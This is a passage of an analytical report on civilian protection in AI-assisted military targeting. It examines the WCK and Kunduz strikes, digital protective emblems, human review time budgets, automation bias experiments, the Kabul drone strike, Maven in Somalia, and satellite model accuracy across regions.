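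As the trucks drove to the warehouse, a locally hired guard on one of them fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander saw this on the drone video and concluded that Hamas was hijacking the aid. The brigade contacted the CLA, which could not reach the team but eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States. Headquarters sent a WhatsApp message to a worker at the warehouse. The exchange seems to have continued after the first missiles hit.

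At the warehouse, the brigade asked to attack the escort vehicles. Its superiors refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander prohibited further strikes around aid convoys that night. When three WCK cars drove away, brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and the cars were now lawful targets. The drone operator also mistakenly believed that a team member had put a gun into one of them. The gunmen had left in a different vehicle.

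Between 23:09 and 23:13, missiles hit the three cars one after another as survivors moved from each to the next. The cars had WCK logos on their roofs, but the drone operators could not see the logos in the dark.

#### Would the missing annex have saved them?

Binskin concluded that the failure to distribute or read the plan contributed significantly. That is probably right, but the brigade had called the CLA about an aid convoy, so it already knew it was watching one. It believed the people in the cars were Hamas.

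A Guardian investigation, carried by the Irish Examiner as *‘Guilt by association’*, gives another reason for doubt. Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, said the workers became potential targets by mixing with armed men whom the brigade presumed to be Hamas. Israeli officers call treating people as targets on this basis "incrimination". If Mendel's account is accurate, a correct label on the drone operator's screen might not have prevented the strikes. Another officer guessed that 99% of qualified officers would have dropped the first bomb. A senior officer who took part in the first Israeli investigation disagreed, saying Mendel had overstepped the rules.

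**Approval by the division commander was therefore the check most likely to have stopped this strike.** The cars were in a zone where every strike required that approval, and Binskin's account records none. If the weapons had stayed locked until the commander agreed, the decision would have gone to the officer who had just ruled out strikes around aid convoys. This check could have worked whether the brigade didn't know about the plan or thought it didn't matter, though the commander might still have believed the report of a gun in the car.

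Binskin attributes one death to the first strike and six to the next two. Those two strikes broke Israeli rules because nobody re-identified the second and third cars. A lock that re-engaged after each missile might have saved those six people.

The IDF decided in August 2026 not to open a criminal investigation, and listed the cars' departure from the agreed route among the reasons for suspicion. Binskin had found that the change of route did not affect the decision to attack, because the brigade had already made it. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the Israeli account, says the military knew its team was unarmed and could clearly see the marked cars, and wants an independent commission. Binskin concluded that the attack was not knowingly directed at the charity.

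#### Tracking vehicles instead of routes

Software should attach a convoy's protection to its vehicles, not to a road and a time. Convoys run late and change their plans, often because the military has held them up. Protection that lapses when a driver takes another road disappears just when soldiers are most likely to be suspicious. A change of route should prompt a call to the convoy.

That requires someone to answer when aid groups call. Binskin recommended guaranteed real-time communications between aid groups and the CLA, markings that work by day and night, and GPS positions that the military can see. After the strike, Israel set up a joint coordination cell, which meets daily and weekly but does not follow operations as they happen.

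### Flags, lights and painted crosses

A marking on the site itself can work even when every office responsible for passing on its protected status has failed to do so. MSF had put two flags on the roof of its Kunduz hospital the day before the attack, and the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light. Central Command nevertheless found that the hospital had no internationally recognised emblem, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night.

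*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) reports that most medical charities use their own logos. Under customary law, a hospital marked with such a logo has the same protection as one marked with an official emblem, as long as the attacker can reasonably understand what the logo means. A crew several miles away at night may not be able to read the logo.

Lighting is an ambiguous signal. The hospital in Kunduz was attacked even though its lights were on. In Khan Yunis, the IDF mentioned the MSF building's darkness, unusual in that area, among the circumstances of the attack. A hospital that turns its lights off to avoid one side's artillery may look abandoned to the other side.

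Protocol I also provides for other signals, including lights, radio, radar beacons and emblems that show up on infrared sensors. These would suit modern weapons better than painted emblems, but only if the attacker's equipment can detect them and the crew knows what they mean.

### The Red Cross digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem to mark computers and networks, such as a hospital's servers, so that military hackers know not to attack them. It would not have helped in Kunduz. The ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem after consulting governments and experts, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

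A hospital would publish the emblem under its internet domain name, with proof that a competent authority had approved its use. A military hacker would look up the domain before an attack and verify the emblem. The draft requirements by Fainchtein and colleagues add three conditions:

- Nobody should be able to detect the check. Otherwise an emblem could serve as an alarm that warns of a coming attack, and armed forces would refuse to look for it.
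- The hospital must be able to remove the emblem without leaving any trace that it was ever there.
- No central authority may control who uses the emblem.

The draft defines assets broadly enough to include physical places, and it mentions possible emblems for schools and water towers. But for now, the protective emblems it describes cover only digital services and must identify the asset by internet domain, which a field clinic in a tent may not have.

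The standard is also years from completion. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has to agree on requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol. The IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* set November 2025 for the final review of the requirements, but they were still a working draft in July 2026. That month the Red Cross launched the project's operational phase with only a prototype, and nobody had yet settled who would certify humanitarian organisations, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). Swissinfo reports that testing will take several years. A related technical report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is due in January 2028, according to the ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

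The design shares a problem with any electronic emblem. After an attack, a hospital would want to prove that the attacker had looked up its emblem, but if the hospital could see who looked, the check would no longer be undetectable. The hospital can prove at most that its emblem was available to look up.

### Emblems that many sensors can read

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose something closer to what Kunduz needed. A hospital would carry several transmitters, and an approaching weapon would go through these steps:

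1. It picks up a radar signal from the hospital's beacon.
2. It works out the beacon's position from the signal and its own GPS position.
3. It asks a database whether there is a protected site at that position.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the site, which answers with an identification number.
5. If the tag answers, it calls off the attack and steers away.

Each step makes the emblem harder to fake but adds another way to miss a real hospital. Jamming can block the GPS signal, and the database may be unreachable. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide unclear cases, but there may not be time for that. The tags they describe have a range of a few metres to several kilometres, and walls or other radio signals can interfere. A missile that flies at 250 metres a second and first picks up the tag's signal at one kilometre has four seconds left. It would be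 safer to turn away as soon as the beacon matches the database, and to use the tag only as extra confirmation.

The proposal also requires new receivers, so armies would have to refit or retire their older weapons. An army that ignores the protected status of hospitals has little reason to pay for this.

Whiteflag, an open protocol that Devitt and colleagues describe, needs less new hardware. Aid groups and armed forces would post protective signs, emergency calls and surrenders as messages on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Smart weapons and existing command systems could read the messages. The record would also prove receipt, so an aid group could see whether its notice had gone beyond the first office that received it. In tests the protocol reached level 5 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, so the technology works but still needs operational trials.

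### Forged signals

A digital signature can show that a recognised authority issued an emblem for a particular site, but not what is inside the building. Fighters could store rockets in a real hospital, or steal its beacon and carry it to a depot. Comparing the beacon's position with the database would expose the stolen beacon but not the rockets.

An enemy could also record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it elsewhere, or steal the secret key that creates valid emblems. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest short-lived credentials as one way to limit the damage from a stolen key. But a besieged hospital with no internet could then have its emblem expire during the fighting. Software should therefore keep protecting a known hospital whose emblem has expired while the expiry is investigated.

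### Revealing a hospital to its attacker

Registering a hospital gives its position to people who might want to bomb it. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross told Swissinfo that people could have raised the same fear in 1864, when armies began marking their ambulances, and that the marking made the ambulances safer.

This is a good answer where both sides mostly obey the law, but a weak one where an attacker hits hospitals on purpose, because that attacker can use a list of hospitals to choose targets. Devitt and colleagues note that The New York Times found evidence that Russian and Syrian forces had intentionally attacked medical facilities in Syria.

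A clinic can reduce the risk by choosing who receives its position. Whiteflag lets it encrypt a message so that only trusted parties can read it, but a position sent to one army may leak to another, and nobody can recall it. Whiteflag's permanent record also conflicts with the demand that a digital emblem leave no trace once removed. The record helps to prove a crime, while a removable emblem helps a clinic hide when the threat changes. A large city hospital whose location everyone knows has more to gain from the record, but a hidden clinic may reasonably decide to send nothing.

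### When there is no signal

Some clinics will stay silent for that reason, and others because they have lost power, only just opened or never heard of the scheme. Software must not treat their silence as permission to attack, just as it must not treat a building's absence from the no-strike list as permission.

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a building is a clinic, and that half of all clinics carry a working beacon. If the weapon hears nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%:

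*(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%*

As more clinics carry beacons, people will be more likely to assume that a building without one is not a clinic, which puts clinics without beacons in greater danger. A beacon's signal should therefore be able to stop an attack, but the absence of a signal should never count towards approving one.

People on the move cannot carry a radar beacon, so Hinck and colleagues suggest marking weapons instead. Manufacturers would put an electronic tag in every portable weapon, and autonomous weapons would have to spare anyone without a tag. In Gaza, a tag reader with enough range might have shown that there was no gun in the WCK car.

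The scheme would need every arms manufacturer to take part and every existing rifle to be tagged. Fighters would have an obvious reason to remove their tags. The scheme would also fail to protect a wounded soldier lying beside a tagged rifle, because the attacking weapon would still classify the soldier as a fighter despite their legal protection.

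## Human review before a strike

If a clinic carries no beacon and appears on no list, its last protection may be a person who checks the target before the strike and can refuse it. Commanders often promise this kind of review. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper added that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. That speed makes his promise harder to keep, because a person cannot check in seconds what used to take a day.

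### What a reviewer needs

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in health care, argues that a doctor cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing high-risk civilian systems be able to interpret and override the output, and that the organisation using the system give them training and authority. The Act exempts military systems, but a targeting reviewer needs the same things.

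A reviewer has authority if their refusal stops the strike, at least until someone more senior overrules it on the record. The sensor operator on the gunship over Kunduz doubted the target but could only voice that doubt. The military lawyer who halted the strike on Mullah Omar in 2001 had authority. Software can erode it. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a form and a phone call to a colonel, a tired officer will approve the doubtful cases. Asking for a written reason for either decision removes that difference in effort.

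Superiors also influence how officers review strikes. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgment as a duty or a hindrance. A reviewer who expects a bad report for slowing the campaign has formal authority but little practical freedom to use it.

The reviewer also needs time and some information from outside the system under review. Extra time is worth little without that information.

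### Two reviewers and one stale record

The coordinates for the Minab strike reportedly came from the official database, so reviewers who checked the target file against that database would have found no discrepancy, no matter how many there were or how much time they had.

A simple formula shows the limit. Let *s* be the share of errors that come from a source every reviewer relies on, so that none of them can see the error. Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer misses any other error. If *k* people review each target independently, the share of errors that gets past all of them is:

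*s + (1 − s) × m^k*

If half of the errors are in the shared record and each reviewer misses 30% of the rest, one reviewer lets through 65% of all errors, two let through 54.5%, and three let through about 51%. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 50%. A single reviewer with a fresh image, who could catch 70% of both kinds of error, would let through 30%.

Shared records are probably a large part of the problem. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. According to this analyst, the agency's rules required a new check of developed targets every three to five years, but updates were far less frequent. Analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. This is one person's testimony, but it is consistent with reports that officials bypassed alerts about old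 intelligence before the Minab strike.

The fresh source could be a new satellite image, a public map or a call to an aid group. The order in which the reviewer sees information also matters. If the screen shows a picture with a yellow box marked "barracks", the reviewer starts by looking for a barracks. It is better to show the picture without the label, ask the reviewer what the building is, and only then reveal what the system proposed. This takes longer, and it will not help with a clinic that looks like a barracks from above.

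A reviewer can also judge only what the screen shows. War on the Rocks separates this from ordinary over-trust, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. AI that sorts and filters may narrow the options before the commander knows there is a choice. The review screen should therefore show everything protected near the target, including places the software ranked as unimportant, along with other targets that offer a similar advantage.

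### The time budget

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day, and 1,000 proposed targets arrive daily. The reviewers have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes for each target. If meals, handovers and slow computers take two hours of each shift, this falls to 12 minutes. If two people must also examine every target, each has six minutes to do so.

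The table applies the full 14,400 minutes to different rates. The third column shows how many staff a command would need in order to spend two hours on each target.

| Targets a day | Time for each with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 340 (average for the first 38 days in Iran) | 42 minutes | 57 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 14.4 minutes | 167 |
| 1,250 (5,000 in 96 hours) | 11.5 minutes | 209 |
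| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 36 seconds | 4,000 |

The last row gives the Pentagon's goal, according to Woodcock and Dorsey, of generating up to 1,000 targets an hour. Forces could not strike that many, but somebody would have to review the ones they chose to strike.

The table suggests that people can verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day if the command has the staff, although Responsible Statecraft argues that they cannot. That would take a team of 167, about a twelfth the size of the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003 whose work 20 soldiers with Maven later matched. The obstacle is finding the staff, because commands adopt such software partly to need fewer people, and trained reviewers are scarce. At 1,000 targets an hour, people could not verify enough of them.

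Reviewers need not spend the same time on every target. If 900 of the 1,000 take five minutes each, the other 100 can have 99 minutes each. The danger is misjudging which targets are easy. A fixed naval base that planners had known about for years would have looked easy, and the school in Minab would have received the same short review. The age of the evidence is a better guide than how familiar the site seems, and a random sample of the targets judged easy should also get the long review.

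#### Lavender

The best-known figure for actual review times comes from Gaza and is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the same reporting, officers could also accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

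Twenty seconds is about a fortieth of the 14.4 minutes above. At that speed, the 20 reviewers could get through all 37,000 names in a little over ten hours.

The Israeli military denied this account when it appeared. It told reporters that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* also states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) partly agree with the military. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they write that the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders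 had chosen to accept.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rule requiring independent examination does not show how long reviewers spent on it, and the accounts of six officers do not establish what the whole army did. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, the error was in their policy, and a reviewer who followed it would have approved the same targets even after 20 minutes. Time-stamped records would show how long each review took. Without them, the 20-second figure is good evidence that some reviews were very short, but it does not establish the average length.

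### How far people trust a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both errors have killed people. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people, in part because the automated system misidentified aircraft and crews were used to relying on its settings. In 1988, the computer aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

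These cases suggest that it should be hard for a crew to overrule a system's finding that something is civilian, but easy to doubt its finding that something is military.

#### Nine thousand people and some aeroplanes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

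Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by less than two points. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure how often people changed their answers and only indirectly how often they trusted the advice too much.

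#### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the team estimated, using a statistical model, that the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians.

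Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that aversion is the more common error. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, roughly all the easier rounds in which they got AI advice, so "rejected" seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

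The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference between the groups, but they did not test this. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, with 77% right against 52%, though the statistical model adjusts for that, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The test covers only wrong advice, not the case where the system gives no warning and the person notices nothing, which is the error that matters most for an unlisted clinic.

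#### Israeli soldiers and a copy of the real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting decision support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system rather than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that more detailed information removed this difference and that the team found no automation bias.

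This is strong evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because a person can distrust a system in general and still miss the one record that is wrong. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but they also made people readier to rely on the system, and a detailed explanation based on an outdated record would be persuasive but wrong. People in an experiment also don't face a queue of 1,000 targets, and they know that nobody will die.

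#### When people can check for themselves

The Australian study of on-screen labels by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested poor visibility in a second round. After 54 cadets had ignored the labels in clear video, the team blurred and darkened the clips and showed them to 27 others. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, and the labels still made no significant difference. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

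In one series of clips shown to the cadets, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the clear version of the clips, the modelled chance of a right decision was 94% for a soldier with a rifle and 32% for a soldier with the camera, so the cadets would usually have shot someone who showed no hostile intent. A correct label did not measurably improve that result.

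In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a robot. When the robot's advice randomly contradicted their identification, they changed their identification in most cases.

The studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but most of them fit the explanation that people defer to the machine when they cannot check its advice and rely on their own judgment when they think they can. Evidence that a reviewer can check is therefore more useful than a general warning about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite supporting research in which the most effective methods against the bias made people verify the output independently.

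They also cite a finding that people make more of these errors with a machine whose accuracy is constant than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who spends 14.4 minutes on each target sees 50 in a shift. If one label in 100 is wrong, the reviewer sees a wrong one about every second day, after roughly a hundred correct ones. Reducing the error rate to one in 1,000 would prevent most of the wrong labels but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

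### The Kabul drone strike, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The strike came three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted in September that it was a mistake.

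Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. US forces had intelligence about another possible attack involving a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. The strike team picked out Ahmadi's car, followed it for about eight hours, and mistook ordinary stops and the loading of containers for preparations for a bombing. Said attributed the error to confirmation bias (the habit of fitting new evidence to what one already believes), mistakes in carrying out the strike, and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of the law of war.

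In Said's public account, AI played no part in the mistake. The team also had eight hours, which is 33 times the 14.4 minutes in the earlier example and far more than most reviewers will get. But it lacked a second source of information. Everyone started from the same warning about a white Corolla, and each further hour of video seemed to confirm it.

The video also showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. Said reported that the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one. The main recommendation was red-teaming, which means putting people in the strike cell whose job is to argue against the team's conclusion. They would have a reason to look for a child. Red-teaming works only if these people can stop the strike and don't rely solely on the same feed and briefing as the rest of the team.

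### Somalia before and after Maven

The experiments measure choices on a screen. A comparison of real strikes with and without AI would be better evidence, and the nearest public attempt appeared on 18 November 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia in December 2017. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book on the project. The strike data come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

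| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this change may be due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap that large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

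Other changes included President Trump's March 2017 designation of parts of Somalia as an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, The Intercept (2020) reported. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), US Africa Command officials said strikes had increased because Somali forces were fighting more and finding more targets.

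The rule change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the looser rules. It would be fairer to compare those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, but that would leave few strikes to count. The best comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, under the same rules. Nobody outside the military can make that comparison, because the list of strikes that used Maven is classified, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article.

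The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. There is a stronger case for its narrower conclusion that these data contain no sign of the reduction in harm that the technology's supporters promised. Maven could still have had a small benefit that the looser rules outweighed.

A 2018 strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child, although human reviewers were present throughout. Pentagon investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

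### Using AI to find civilians

The Somali figures understate the case for giving reviewers AI. Most of the harm at the strike sites Khan's team visited involved a failure to detect civilians. Software doesn't get bored and can monitor every part of every video feed at once. A detector that only looked for people might have spotted the child in Kabul, and two minutes was enough time to hold fire. Such a detector could not make anyone a target, and the same is true of a recogniser that can only call off an attack.

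Shereshevsky agrees that military AI may help forces tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but wants this tested by experiment rather than decided by theory. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the company gave no evidence of lives saved in the reported reply.

A detector's effect on civilians depends on what people ask it to find. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. If Barakat is right, nobody established who was in the vehicle before the attack.

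The early models were also unreliable. According to Manson's book, as reported by Bot Mutiny, they were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Current models are surely much better, but public figures on how well they find civilians are lacking.

A second argument is that AI saves time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how software could take over technical details and free people to work on compliance with the law, though only "in a perfect world". The benefit depends on how the command uses the saved time. Suppose that eight of a reviewer's 14.4 minutes per target are spent finding files and filling in forms, and that software takes over all of this. The reviewer could then examine the evidence for 14.4 minutes instead of 6.4. But the command could instead keep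 the examination at 6.4 minutes and send through 2,250 targets a day, up from 1,000.

More targets can also mean more harm even if each review is as good as before. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If reviewers wrongly approve one in 100 in both cases, and forces strike everything they approve, the number of wrongful strikes rises from one a year to about 180. Shereshevsky worries mainly about lawful strikes, since armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or reach them all. As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany discuss presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. They acknowledge that this could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

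### The people who do this work in the US military

In August 2022, after the Kabul strike and Khan's investigation, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It called for specialists at the regional commands to help staff understand where civilians live and what they depend on. It also called for red teams and other measures against confirmation bias, and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past strikes and spread the lessons. These people could give a reviewer information from outside the targeting system. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, which makes it harder for a later secretary to abolish than the rest of the plan.

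The size of the cuts since 2025 is hard to establish. Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, reportedly moved to close the programme and the centre. Central Command has denied that it is down to one person on the mission, but has not said how many remain.

Some public reporting on civilian harm continues. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted in August 2026 that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

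Those assessments matter to reviewers as well as to the public, because reviewers rely on them to learn that an approval was wrong. Somebody has to investigate the strike, trace the error to a record or a decision, and tell the people who approved it. A command that has cut the staff who do this may still have officers approving strikes, but those officers will have little way to learn which of their approvals killed civilians.

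## Testing the protections under changed conditions

A test that includes the changes a war brings can find some of the wrong approvals that a command would otherwise discover only by investigating after people have died.

### Four ways that conditions change

Buildings look different when a system moves from desert to forest, when its images come from a different sensor, or when shells have damaged the roof. Images of a hospital then no longer resemble those the model was trained on, even though the building is still a hospital.

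Protected sites become more common when displaced families move into empty barracks and aid groups open field clinics. Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings that look like barracks, and civilians live in ten of them before the war and 200 during it. With the same 10% miss rate, a detector would miss one civilian-occupied building before the war and 20 during it.

When a building changes use but looks the same, an image of it means something different, as with the clinic in the old barracks.

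Some changes are deliberate deceptions, such as painting a red cross on an ammunition depot or hiding the markings of a real hospital. Because the enemy adapts to the system, test results from a month ago may no longer apply.

The table compares how the three safeguards respond. Training data exclusion here means removing hospitals from the training data altogether.

| Change | Training data exclusion | Runtime rules | Human review |
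|---|---|---|---|
| New appearance | The model must give an unfamiliar hospital some other label, possibly "barracks" | A check of coordinates still works for listed places; a recogniser of emblems gets worse | Gets worse with poor images, but a reviewer can ask for another source |
| New frequencies | More protected buildings mean more wrong labels | New sites have no protection until somebody lists them | More cases arrive, so each gets less time |
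| New meaning | No help, because the image is the same | Works if somebody has updated the record, or if an age limit returns the proposal | Works only with fresh information from outside the system |
| Deception | The enemy can look for disguises that work, and retraining is slow | Paint does not affect a check of coordinates, but a false registration does | A reviewer with time can spot contradictions, but may also come to distrust genuine signs |

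Runtime rules handle changes in appearance best, because a hospital's coordinates stay the same when its roof burns. But the rules depend on someone having recorded those coordinates. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu, 2024), a UNICEF project, reports that only about 7,000 of Kenya's estimated 33,000 schools have GPS coordinates. A no-strike list built from those records would omit about 26,000 schools even before a war changed conditions.

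### What satellite models lose across years and regions

Much of the public evidence on recognising buildings from above comes from *Functional Map of the World* (2017), a collection of more than a million satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Its first tests used images from the same mix of places and years as the training data, and hospitals were hard to recognise even under those conditions. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.46 for hospitals, 0.56 for educational institutions, 0.66 for military facilities and 0.74 for places of worship. That model also used information such as the time and location of each image. With images alone, the score for hospitals was about 0.4.

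The collection also has few images from some places with recent wars. It covers 18,750 sites in the United States but only 540 in Iran, 35 in Afghanistan and 19 in the Palestinian territories.

*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a version of this collection called FMoW-WILDS, in which models train on images taken between 2002 and 2013 and then classify images taken between 2016 and 2018. The usual training set has 76,863 images, according to *Suitability Filter* (2025). The main score is the model's accuracy in the world region where it performs worst. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that this region is generally Africa, which has the second-fewest training images.

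A standard model classified 32.3% of images correctly in its worst region. Adding images from the later period to the training data raised this to 48.6%, so the difficulty of the later images alone did not explain the low score. Three training methods intended to improve robustness scored between 30.0% and 31.7%, no better than ordinary training. The gap between regions appeared only when the test images also came from a later period than the training images, so testing across regions alone would not have revealed it.

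More recent methods have raised these scores, some much more than others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, trained a separate classifier for each year and gave more weight to the years whose images most resembled the new ones. They used ResNet-50, an older type of network, and the score for the worst region hardly improved. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) started from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and did better. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) used a larger version of CLIP and adapted it with 16 unlabelled images from the new setting.

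| Accuracy on images from 2016–2018 | All regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| *WILDS*, ordinary training | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ordinary training | 46.7% | 30.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, weighted by year | 50.2% | 31.5% |
| *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* | Not given | 42.8% |
| *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* | 61.4% | 46.7% |

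Even the best of these models was wrong more than half the time in its worst region. This figure overstates the danger for targeting, because many mistakes among the 62 categories are harmless, such as labelling an office building as a shopping mall. The scores do not separate these from the dangerous mistake of labelling a hospital as a military facility. The models are also small compared with what a military could use in late 2026. The results are good evidence that accuracy falls across years and regions, but they cannot provide an error rate for Maven.

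#### Finding schools in ten African countries

A model built for one category can do far better. Tingzon and colleagues trained models to decide whether a satellite image 300 metres across contains a school. They combined misses and false alarms into a score where 1 is perfect, and their best models scored above 0.96 in all ten countries. Models usually transferred well to neighbouring countries, such as from Benin to Ghana, but those trained in countries with few school images, such as Botswana, transferred less well. Hospitals, mosques and government buildings probably caused some of the false alarms in cities, because they can look like schools.

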